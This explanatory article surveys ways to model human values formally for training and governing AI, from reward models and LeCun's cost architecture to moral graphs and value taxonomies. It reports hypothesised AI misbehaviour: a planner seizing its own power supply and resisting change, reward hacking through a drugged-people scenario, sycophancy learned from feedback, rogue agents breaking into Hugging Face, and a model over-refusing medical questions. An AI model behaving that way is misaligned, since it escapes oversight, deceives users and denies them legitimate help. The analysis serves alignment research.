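# Formal, interpretable models of human values for training and governing AI systems

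## What is a critic, and why would it need a model of human values?

A formal, interpretable model of human values is a description of what people care about that a computer can calculate with and a person can read and correct. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers train AI systems by scoring what the systems do, and operators need limits on what a system may do once it is running. Today the scores come mostly from large neural networks whose workings nobody can easily read, and the limits come from separate guidelines, filters and lists of permissions. A good model of values could supply both the scores and the limits.

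A *critic* is any component that scores situations, actions or outputs so that the scores can train or steer a system. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and feedback. Specialists there often use it more narrowly, for a component that supplies one particular kind of score.

### One assistant and two replies

Suppose someone planning to open a café shows an AI assistant a budget and asks what it thinks. The budget leaves out the rent. Reply A praises the menu and the location and wishes the user luck. Reply B points out the missing rent.

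The assistant's *policy* is the rule it uses to select a reply. In a language model, the policy is the trained network, which gives every possible reply a probability, such as 0.7 for the praise and 0.3 for the correction. The *reward* is the number the system receives for a reply, and training changes the policy to increase rewards. If the reward reflects only the user's immediate reaction, the praise might earn 0.8 and the correction 0.2, so training would teach the assistant to flatter users.

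A reply also has later consequences. Two turns later, the user who got praise discovers the missing rent and is furious, for a reward of −1, while the user who got the correction has a working budget, for a reward of 0.8. Reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ for every turn of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward two turns ahead counts for 0.9² = 0.81 of its size. Praise then totals 0.8 − 0.81 = −0.01, and the correction totals 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.8, or about 0.85.

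A *value function* estimates this total from a given point onwards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. While the assistant still picks praise seven times in ten, the value of the situation is 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × 0.85, about 0.25. Many training methods compare each action with this estimate. A correction is worth 0.60 more than the estimate, so the method makes corrections more likely, and praise is worth 0.26 less, so the method makes praise less likely. In this arrangement, specialists call the policy the "actor" and the value function the "critic", which is the narrow sense of "critic".

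The arithmetic works the same way whatever the rewards measure. In chess the rules supply them. No rule supplies a number for good advice about a café, and developers of language models fill the gap by learning from human feedback. People look at pairs of replies and mark the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the *reward model*, to give the preferred reply a higher score, usually on the assumption that only the difference between the scores matters:

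P(people prefer B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives B a score of 1.6 and A a score of 0.5, it predicts that 75 per cent of choices will go to B. Training adjusts the network until such predictions fit the choices people made. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, because only the difference between them matters. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model. This step normally includes a penalty for drifting far from the assistant's original behaviour, since the scores are least reliable for replies unlike the ones people compared. Some developers use a language model instead of people to make the comparisons.

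### Two meanings of "value"

The word "value" has two largely unrelated meanings here. The 0.85 in the café example is a forecast of future reward, while honesty is a value in the sense of something people care about. If the reward counts clicks, the value function forecasts clicks, and it can do so perfectly without any connection to human values.

Psychology has a widely shared definition of values in the ordinary sense. Schwartz (2022) lists six features of all human values. They are beliefs tied to feeling. They refer to desirable goals that move people to act, and they hold across particular actions and situations. People use them as standards for judging actions, other people and events, and rank them by importance. When several values bear on a decision, their relative importance guides what the person does. The European Social Survey (2023), which asks people across Europe about their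 values, gives honesty and obedience as examples of values that hold across situations, since either may matter at work, in sport, in politics or among strangers.

That breadth distinguishes a human value from a norm, a preference or a goal. A *norm* permits, requires or forbids an action in given circumstances; for example, an assistant must not approve a budget without checking the costs. A *preference* ranks one option over another with no reason attached, as when a rater picks reply B. A *goal*, in the everyday sense, is a state of affairs that someone is trying to reach, such as opening the café by spring. That goal ends when the café opens, whereas a value such as honesty has no end point.

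The distinctions matter because human feedback data consists of preferences. One rater may pick the correction because they value honesty, another because they value prudence with money, and a third because B was shorter. A rater who cares more about kindness may pick the praise. The reward model receives only the choice each rater made, without the reason, so some researchers want "thick" models of value that keep the reasons.

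### A fixed cost, a learned forecast and guardrails

In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the system. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, placed its source inside the system in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The paper sketches a whole architecture for a system that acts in the world, and it shows unusually clearly where a model of human values would go because it keeps scoring separate from everything else. LeCun still pursues the general approach. He left Meta in late 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build systems that predict the results of actions and choose between them, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

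In the 2022 design a perception module estimates the current state of the world, written s. A world model predicts how the state would change after a given action. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. The cost module reduces any state, real or predicted, to a single number that LeCun describes as the system's discomfort. Lower is better, so the cost is a reward with its sign reversed. It has two parts:

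C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*. Designers write it in advance, and learning cannot change it. It is a weighted sum of terms, u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) and so on, each giving the machine one drive. LeCun's examples for a robot include costs for physical damage and low energy reserves, and a lower cost when people nearby show joy. He argues that the module has to stay fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Meta's summary from four months earlier, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), also lists breaches of hard-coded behavioural constraints among these costs.

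The trainable critic (TC) predicts future intrinsic cost (IC). The machine stores each state in memory with its time and intrinsic cost. Later it retrieves a state from time τ and the cost recorded an interval δ afterwards, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ))². In more elaborate versions, the critic predicts a discounted sum of future costs, which makes it a value function with the sign reversed.

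To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module scores all the predicted states. The actor revises the sequence until the total cost stops falling. The machine then carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control.

Two years later LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, divided the objective by purpose. A task objective measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which nobody can alter, score every predicted state along the way. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

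task cost(final state) + sum of guardrail costs(every state)

In the café example, a guardrail might add a large penalty to any predicted state in which the user believes something false because of the assistant. A plan that ends with a happy customer but passes through such a state would then score worse than a plan in which the assistant mentions the rent.

A model of human values would enter this machine through the intrinsic cost and the guardrails. In the intrinsic cost, it would be a training signal, because the critic learns to forecast that cost, and so whatever the designers put there affects the machine's plans. In the guardrails, it would limit action, because they constrain a plan before the machine carries it out.

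If the planner adds the terms together, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail. A designer who wants an absolute limit has to make the planner discard every plan that violates it. The configurator may also change the weights from task to task, and a weight of zero would switch a term off. LeCun recognises a danger of this kind and recommends that the configurator only reweight the fixed terms, because freer adjustment could make the guardrails hard to control.

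The third gap is in the design's fast mode. Because planning is slow, this mode uses a policy network that turns the current state straight into an action without consulting the world model or the cost module. The network learns to imitate the machine's earlier plans, so the guardrails influence fast actions only through that imitation. Checking a fast action would take a separate step and a description of the limits that works outside the planner.

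*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) compares the intrinsic cost to basic needs such as hunger and pain, and changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. This matches the intuition that people learn most of their values. But the critic can learn only to forecast the intrinsic cost, so the machine's values would depend on what the designers write into that fixed cost. Honesty, for example, would matter to the machine only to the extent that dishonesty tends to lead to some hard-wired discomfort later.

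### The dispute over what to write

LeCun's paper gives the intrinsic cost only a few sentences. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how to control brain-like AI, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what code to write for it.

Byrnes's argument begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, the drives that LeCun names. A programmer could implement hunger as a cost that rises as the battery runs down. If the world model predicts that people may decline to recharge the machine, plans in which the machine controls its own power supply have a lower cost, so the planner picks them. Pain and curiosity lead to similar plans. Alignment researchers call this pattern "instrumental convergence": for almost any goal, a system does better if it keeps running, holds resources and prevents others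 from changing it. Byrnes thinks deleting the three drives would not help much, because curiosity may be essential to learning and because a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, has the same effect. He also thinks treating the machines kindly would not help much, because people who respond to kindness do so from motives that hunger and pain do not supply.

The machine therefore needs social motives as well, and Byrnes turns the paper's hints about them into a concrete recipe. Raters watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether people nearby feel joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. The designers train a network to predict a weighted average of these scores, then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. If the robot strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin until they thanked it constantly,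 joy, company and praise would all get the highest score and pain the lowest.

The scene is deliberately extreme, and Byrnes presents it as one of a near-endless number of odd cases. It illustrates that two learned scores have to stay accurate in situations unlike any in their training. The frozen network has to judge scenes far from the labelled video, and the trainable critic has to forecast the cost of plans far from anything in memory. A planner makes both problems worse because it searches for low cost, and so tends to find plans that a score wrongly rates as low-cost. This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

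One reader of the post pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal representations rather than raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might ease the frozen network's problem, but replied that people would then have to label representations they cannot interpret, and that these would keep changing as the world model learned while the cost module stayed fixed. Another reader answered that "fixed" could mean "updated slowly, with governance and caution", with designers revising the cost between versions of the system and slowing the world model's learning enough for people to keep up. This is a sensible way to maintain a cost function, but it leaves open what the first version should contain.

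More ambitiously, one reader suggested scoring outcomes by how people today would judge them if they were fully informed and had not been manipulated. The reader granted that a capable system could understand this standard and that making the system pursue it could still be hard. Someone else observed that GPT-4 had already learned some moral reasoning from human writing. Byrnes knew of no way to turn such an ability into an intrinsic cost. He guesses that the human counterpart of that cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, perhaps a few thousand, and that nobody knows what the lines are.

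Readers disagreed about the heroin case itself. One argued that on some theories of welfare, which count only pleasure or satisfied desires, the people on the beds might be better off. Byrnes replied that people who hold those theories would also regret switching on such a machine, because its odd behaviour would not reliably serve their ideals either. The exchange still shows a separate problem, that even careful people disagree about what "well-being" in a cost function should mean.

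*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a more favourable view of the design. The machine makes explicit plans with a separate world model, so if people can decode the predicted states, they can check a plan for catastrophic ones before the machine carries it out. This is an advantage over a policy network that emits actions directly. The essay concedes that the paper never specifies the guardrail terms, and one commenter doubted that a purely internal term could make the system safe, because a term about people has to identify them in a world model that may be unreadable and keep changing.

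LeCun's later statements name some of the cost terms. In August 2025 he put submission to humans and empathy at the top, with many simple rules such as "Don't run people over" beneath them, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports. Engineers could write the rule about running people over today, since a car can detect a pedestrian. But Byrnes says nobody can turn the name of a human value, such as empathy, into a cost term.

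LeCun is not alarmed by the gap. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about that year's incidents with rogue agents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed leaky containment and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Better containment would probably have stopped that break-in. But if the agents did follow their instructions, the instructions left out something that any employee would have understood, and a model of values is meant to supply it.

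Byrnes is reasoning about a machine that existed only on paper, so no experiment settles his case. He makes two claims of different strength. He is nearly certain that LeCun's list, as written, would produce a dangerous system, though he says the list is easy to improve. He also holds that nobody has a list good enough to give strong reason to expect a safe system. The second claim matters more, and none of the replies overturns it.

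### Setting values directly in the critic

Byrnes and LeCun both focus on the fixed cost, while Seth Herd, who comes from computational neuroscience, focuses on the learned forecast. In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), he proposes that the two meanings of "value" may be nearly the same in people. On this view, when someone values freedom, a part of the brain that works like a value function gives the concept of freedom a high estimate of future reward.

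If a red light comes on exactly three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet, the mouse's brain gradually learns to release dopamine at the light. When the light predicts food only half the time, the brain releases about half as much. This is roughly how a value function behaves. Human brain scans show activity consistent with dopamine release for both money and social rewards. Herd extrapolates from there to abstract ideals and acknowledges the lack of direct data. However, he also notes that the dopamine response to four pellets shrinks if the animal has recently received ten, so the brain does not seem to be maximising any single fixed quantity.

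If a critic of this kind governed an AI system's choices, developers could try to edit the critic. They would wait until the system had learned good concepts but was still under their control, prompt it to think about human flourishing, and then strengthen the connections from whatever representations were active into the critic. The critic would then give high scores to plans that the system represents as leading to human flourishing. Herd likes the idea because a critic would be much simpler to adjust than the many interacting habits in the rest of the network.

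Herd acknowledges that developers would still have to decide what they want, find out which representations the prompt activates, and stop the critic's scores from shifting later. A commenter raised a deeper objection, again using the example of heroin. The brain's reward circuitry would score heroin very highly, yet most people do not want it. The commenter attributed their refusal to the actor's learned habits, which a copy of the critic alone would lack. Herd answered that a person who thinks ahead also predicts withdrawal and misery, which the critic scores very low. The two came close to agreeing that actor and critic both carry the information. That is a problem for steering a system through its critic, because editing the critic would then change only part of what the system in effect values. "Human flourishing" would also still be whatever pattern the prompt activated, which nobody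 could check by reading it.

### Four requirements

These disputes yield four demands on a model of human values.

The model must be *formal*, meaning that a calculation must determine the score or verdict for any case within its scope. The instruction "Show empathy" is not formal in this sense. Byrnes is requesting something formal when he asks exactly what code to write.

People must be able to read it. A reader should be able to see which considerations produced a score and how much each one counted, and to correct one without changing the others.

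An ordinary reward model meets the first demand but not the second. It gives every reply an exact number, but it computes that number from millions or billions of learned weights, none of which stands for honesty or kindness. If reply B scores 1.6 and reply A scores 0.5, the scores don't show whether B did better because it mentioned the rent, because it was shorter, or because it resembled replies that raters happened to like. Researchers can probe the network for clues, but those clues don't fully specify what it rewards. A developer who finds that the scores favour flattery has no rule to delete, and must collect new comparisons, retrain, and test whether the scores changed where they should and nowhere else.

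The same model must serve both training and governance. Training needs graded scores for a very large number of outputs, including poor ones, so that the policy has a direction in which to improve. Governance needs a decision before an action takes effect, with reasons an operator can check. A *governor* makes this decision, permitting, blocking or changing actions while the system runs. In LeCun's fast mode, the trained policy acts without the planner, so guardrails that exist only in the planner do not constrain it. If developers write the training signal and the limits separately, the two can become inconsistent, and the system may learn to pursue what its governor forbids.

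The model must also *allow for differing interpretations*. Two people can both rank honesty first and still disagree about the café. One takes honesty to mean saying nothing false, so reply A passes, because the menu and the location are good. The other takes it to mean telling people what they need to know, so reply A fails. Each has a different *grounding* of honesty, a statement of what the value means in a given setting that someone can check or score. A model that averages the two would give reply A a middling mark that matches neither person's judgement.

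## Are preferences enough to represent values?

Developers who train a reward model on people's choices assume, at least for practical purposes, that those choices represent people's values. Much research on aligning language models rests on the same assumption. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed how 94 papers about "value alignment" treated values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences in place of values. About 87 per cent relied on maximising a utility, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant.

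The reviewers started with four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. All four starting papers use human comparisons of a system's outputs, so the sample was bound to lean towards preferences. The figures therefore describe the human-feedback tradition better than they describe alignment research as a whole. Two annotators agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines value, but only 53 per cent of the time on whether its account of values was "thin" or "thick", so the finding that 3 per cent of the papers were thick is rough.

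The thick/thin distinction comes from philosophy. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) explains that a thin concept such as "good" evaluates something while describing almost nothing about it, whereas a thick concept such as "cruel" or "honest" both evaluates and describes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the distinction to compare three ways of representing what people care about. In one example, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks a chatbot what she should do. A preference ordering might rank "recommend keeping the baby" above "recommend abortion". Free text might contain "pro-life", "pro-choice" or "follow Biblical teachings". A thick model would contain what people look for when deciding what to say to her, such as chances for her to talk to a mentor she trusts.

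### From choices to a utility function

A *utility function* gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of such a function. One condition is that the person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. Another is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem is powerful because it doesn't depend on what the person wants or why.

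Real people choose inconsistently, so machine learning researchers usually add noise. In the commonest model, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

where U is the utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the reward-model formula from the café example. Raising β to 3 would lift the predicted share of choices for the better reply from 75 to 96 per cent, and at β = 0 the person might as well toss a coin.

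Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the outlook built on this mathematics "preferentist". Its adherents model people as approximate maximisers of a utility function and treat maximising expected utility as the standard of rationality. They define an aligned system as one that satisfies its user's preferences or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences. Few researchers hold all these views as a doctrine, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most alignment methods assume at least two of them.

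### What a ranking leaves out

Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who repeatedly puts work ahead of family makes the same choices whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure from other people. Similarly, a person who scrolls through a feed every night out of compulsion produces the same clicks as a person who enjoys it. A recommender system trained on those clicks will show both people more of the same content and score well by its own measure in both cases.

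The system may also have helped produce the preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI, so satisfying their expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects them or has shaped what they want. The assistant in the café example could teach its user to expect praise, and the user's ratings would then make praise look like the right policy.

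Even a sincere and stable choice is hard to extend to new cases if nobody knows the reason for it. The café raters who chose the correction for its honesty and those who chose it for its brevity would choose differently between a long correction and short flattery. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong basic unit because people construct them from reasons and values, and that a model of someone's values has to include what those preferences came from.

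Reasons also matter in disagreements between people. If one community ranks free speech above moderating harmful posts and another ranks them in reverse, a preference model contains only the two opposite orderings. In an argument, one side might say that free speech helps people find the truth and the other that abuse drives some people out of the discussion, and each could answer the other. Edelman and colleagues add that in a model without reasons, the abolition of slavery looks like a change of taste.

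A separate difficulty is that a utility function must rate one of two options higher or rate them equal, and some choices don't seem to fit either case. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were equal, a small improvement to either, such as slightly better pay abroad, would settle the choice, yet many people would still be torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl as evidence that such gaps exist. Li reports that about half of the participants in those experiments made choices inconsistent with the standard model.

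Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the single utility function with a three-stage model of human decisions, which they call Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide. The first stage scores the options separately on each value, so the prospective migrant would get one assessment for freedom and another for security. The second weighs these assessments against each other as far as the person can, and leaves options unranked where the person cannot. The third picks an action from the resulting ordering. Preferences remain in the model as an output of the second stage. They offer the framework as a description of how people decide, not as a design for an AI system.

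### The case for keeping preferences

Preferences are easy to collect, and a researcher can test a model of them by checking whether it predicts choices that were not used to fit it. None of the alternatives has a comparable record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves grant that the assumption of preference-maximising has been "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics, and that a utility function is compact. A list of comparisons between all possible courses of events could capture incomplete preferences faithfully, but it would be impossibly long and give little help with a new decision.

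The approach also assumes little about morality. In a 2018 research agenda quoted by Smart and colleagues, Jan Leike and colleagues described their method as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided they could supply enough feedback. A company can train a model this way without first deciding whether autonomy matters more than tradition. The approach is democratic in a sense, since experts can't dismiss a person's choice for failing to express a proper value. Economists also argue, as Li explains, that people's well-being rises as they get what they prefer, so satisfied preferences can serve as a proxy for welfare. The proxy fails when people are misinformed or have come to want very little because of hardship.

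Defenders of preferences respond to such failures by correcting the data. They may exclude choices driven by addiction, estimate what people would choose if fully informed, or use people's preferences about their own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Philosophers call the results "laundered" preferences.

Edelman and colleagues reply that laundering preferences requires a standard that preferences cannot supply. Somebody must decide what full information includes and which influences count as distortions. Even a survey that leaves preferences uncorrected depends on such judgements, because the researcher must choose which of infinitely many comparisons to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, the researcher has to know to ask about conflicts between truth and kindness, or about promises that have become hard to keep.

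The reply refutes the claim that preferences are neutral, but it is a much weaker objection to using them in practice. A developer could openly adopt a modest standard, such as excluding choices that people later regret, and keep all the convenience of preferences. Thick models also require outside judgements, and more of them.

*Position* (2026) rejects preferentism on different grounds. It argues that coherent and locally legitimate preferences often cause social harm, and sees this as a bigger problem than preferences' failure to describe values fully. It therefore argues that alignment should start from minimum standards that nobody can negotiate away. This also challenges Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want each AI system to follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. *Position* warns that a negotiation among people with harmful values could end by endorsing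 those values. Representing such values more richly would be more accurate but would not make them less harmful.

### The trouble with plain text

The obvious way to include reasons is to write them down. Companies already state their models' principles in ordinary language in documents called constitutions, which they can use to generate training signals. Text is flexible, anyone can read it and suggest changes, and language models interpret it very well.

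Edelman and colleagues object that a text instruction does not determine how a system should act on it. They imagine a system instructed to be helpful and a student who wants the answers to a take-home exam. Supplying the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts might do some of both. The instruction does not specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the model relies on patterns from its training and may respond differently next time. Changes to the instruction have unpredictable effects for the same reason. If developers add "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start refusing every medical question. Its behaviour under two principles is also a poor predictor of its behaviour under three.

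Principles can still be vague when they come from the public. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project invited about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and one of the resulting statements was that the AI should be fun. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, to select the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn of a conversation with a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin. When the parent was overwhelmed, Claude chose a principle about encouraging "life, liberty, and personal security", which gives almost no guidance about what to say. This is a single conversation picked by critics of constitutions, but the principle is clearly too vague to help.

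The objection to stating values as text works best against short lists of slogans. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law, although it is also text, because it comes with precedents, roles and procedures for interpretation. By that standard, a constitution that ranked its principles, explained them and worked through hard cases would have a good deal of structure. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a model told simply to be "wise" might do well by drawing on what it had learned about wisdom from human writing. They object that nobody could then find out how the model interpreted the word, or whether it had learned the best human values or merely the average ones.

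### What a thick model commits to

Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model of value to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. Such a model might accept as values only what people regard as part of living well, so friendship would count but acquiring wealth as a means to something else would not. It might require a link to real life, so that a norm counts only if a community accepts it, or require that a value prove useful from many people's standpoints. Or it might require a new value to improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. A value like respect could improve on both honesty and tact if it explained when each should come first.

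This structure is meant to help with new cases. In the exam example, a thick model would connect helping students to their learning, and the system could reason from that connection. Edelman and colleagues have not shown that this works at any scale. In their comparison of the three approaches, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their most detailed example is the moral graph, which Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord had built earlier at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, with a grant from OpenAI.

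### Building a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for a place that is open and quiet enough for conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes. They then define a value as a set of such criteria that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

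A "values card" describes a value with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to pay attention to. "Honesty" splits into several values when written this way. One card, Epistemic Humility, lists doubts about one's own claim and the line between fact and speculation. Another, Honest Exchange, lists precise wording and openings for the other person to share what they know. Two people who both say they value honesty can see from the cards whether they mean the same thing.

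Few people describe their values in this format unprompted, so a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews them. It asks about choices they have made or people they admire, and what they paid attention to. One participant began by writing that abortion is murder and that the girl considering an abortion should do what Jesus would want. When questioned, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and how her faith had matured since. The chatbot drafted a card called Religious Adherence about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She approved it for Christians only, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their religion would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users.

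That assurance is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exercise. In an early report, *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute says its goal is one model that works for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures. The finished card is not limited to Christians either.

After the interviews, software merges cards that express the same value, and the remaining values are then linked in a graph. A participant considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learned to choose by A would no longer need B there, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it with something else. People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes short stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If a majority agree, the two values are linked in the graph. For the parent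 of a boy who won't do his homework, participants linked instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, since both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity seemed the better way to achieve it. They did not link igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, which are different goods.

The result is a set of scenarios, contexts, users, values and links, written G = (S, C, U, V, E). To rank the values in a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. It models a walker who follows links from each value to a wiser one, sometimes jumps to a random value, and always jumps from a value with no outgoing links. A value's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

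Suppose participants judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. Counting links gives A and D one each. A random walk along the links that jumps to a random value 15 per cent of the time, the usual setting, gives scores of about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. D scores highest because the judgement in favour of A also counts indirectly towards D. This assumes that wisdom is transitive, so that D is also wiser than B, and the researchers acknowledge that they have only limited evidence for this.

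### Five hundred Americans and three questions

For the case study, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions for a chatbot: the girl's, the one about the boy's homework, or a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle of judgements. In about 4 per cent of cases the researchers found no balancing value and left the conflict out of the graph.

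Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well. Each participant saw their value placed next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought the position fair. Participants whose first message sounded ideological were as likely as the rest to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. The researchers also ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, on Pol.is, the voting platform used for Collective Constitutional AI. The moral graph scored higher on every question the researchers judged relevant.

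These are measures of satisfaction, and the procedure favoured high ones because participants could keep editing their cards until they were happy with them. The format also removes some disagreements before anyone votes. Klingefjord and colleagues say that conflicts of value are often illusory because one side has offered a slogan, which by their definition is not a value. "Abortion is murder" is a slogan, but it is also a moral claim that many people sincerely hold, and a list of things to attend to cannot express it. The graph reaches agreement partly by leaving that claim out, which is a judgement from outside, much like those Edelman and colleagues find in laundered preferences.

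The study offers some evidence that the graph can reflect participants' experience. The researchers found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, Informed Autonomy, appeared in 22 per cent of them. As the researchers added links from more participants, that value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Nobody had designated these participants as experts beforehand. However, this evidence covers only one value on one question, and the researchers had to choose what counted as relevant experience.

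Their test of whether cards carry over to new situations is less convincing. They showed participants cards from their own scenario and the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2 per cent of the time and from the others 38.3 per cent of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that values generalise. But the software had already selected cards that resembled each participant's own value, and cards too general to belong to any one scenario would produce the same result.

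Klingefjord and colleagues name other limits. Every participant was American, and a value that is wise for a person may be wrong for a chatbot, which is not the user's friend or therapist. GPT-4 wrote the stories that the links depend on, and a persuasive story could have swayed the votes. The study also stopped before training a model. The researchers proposed having human annotators or a language model rate replies against the winning card for each context. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a $5,550 grant for the next step, fine-tuning an open-source model.

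The graph's links are formal, so a computer can rank the cards without understanding them. In training, though, a critic would have to judge replies against the cards, which takes interpretation. For example, the person or model applying a card has to decide whether a reply offers the other person "openings" to share what they know.

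## How can a value be written down formally?

A stricter approach than values cards ties each value to conditions that a computer can check from recorded facts. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) develops this approach with an example from uHelp, an app people use to find everyday help among those they know, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party.

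Single parents in Barcelona who discussed the app with its developers wanted fairness to mean that nobody asks for more help than they give, because they worried about members who would always ask and never offer. A community that supports older people rejected this definition, because its older members expected to ask for help without volunteering. That community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. A program that checked one community's definition would therefore give the wrong answer for the other.

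### Labels, properties and links

Osman and d'Inverno write a value as a *taxonomy*, a diagram in which general ideas branch into more specific ones:

V = (N, E, I)

N is the set of points in the diagram, or nodes. A *label node* holds an abstract idea in words, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A *property node* holds a condition that a computer can check, such as a comparison between two counts. E is the set of links, each running from a more general idea to a more specific one. I gives each node an importance score, or leaves it undefined. For uHelp, the taxonomy of fairness looks like this:

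- fairness
  - reciprocity
    - balanced give and take
      - property p₁: a member's requests are in proportion to their offers of help
      - property p₂: a member's requests are in proportion to the times the app chose them to help
  - fair treatment
    - balanced division of labour
      - property p₃: volunteers' shares of the tasks are close to equal
    - fitting reward (no property yet)

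Each property is a grounding of fairness. Osman and d'Inverno include both p₁ and p₂ to show how a grounding can improve with experience. They imagine a community that starts with p₂ and finds that the app stops some members from asking for help because they are never chosen, even though they volunteer often. The community then adds p₁, which gives credit for offers.

An idea can have more than one parent. For example, "equal treatment" belongs under both "equality" and "social justice". The links cannot form a loop, because an idea cannot be more general than itself.

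Property nodes must be leaves, so nothing can branch from them. A condition about counting requests cannot be more general than the idea of reciprocity, so it makes no sense as that idea's parent. One property could in principle sit above another, but then the computer would have to verify that the upper condition covers the lower one. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, a longer account of the model, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) add that properties at different depths would raise the question of whether depth should affect a property's weight in the final score. They adopt the rule to keep the model simple and say later work may relax it.

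### Why importance has to average out

In the uHelp example, importance runs from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for the greatest support, with 0 for indifference. Schwartz's survey uses a similar scale from −1 to 7. The scores within a taxonomy have to be *coherent*, meaning that a parent's importance follows from its children's. For example, it would be incoherent to rate fairness as vital but every specific form of it as unimportant.

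Osman and d'Inverno set three conditions on the calculation. The order of the children makes no difference. If all the children have the same score, the parent has that score too. Raising a child's score never lowers the parent's.

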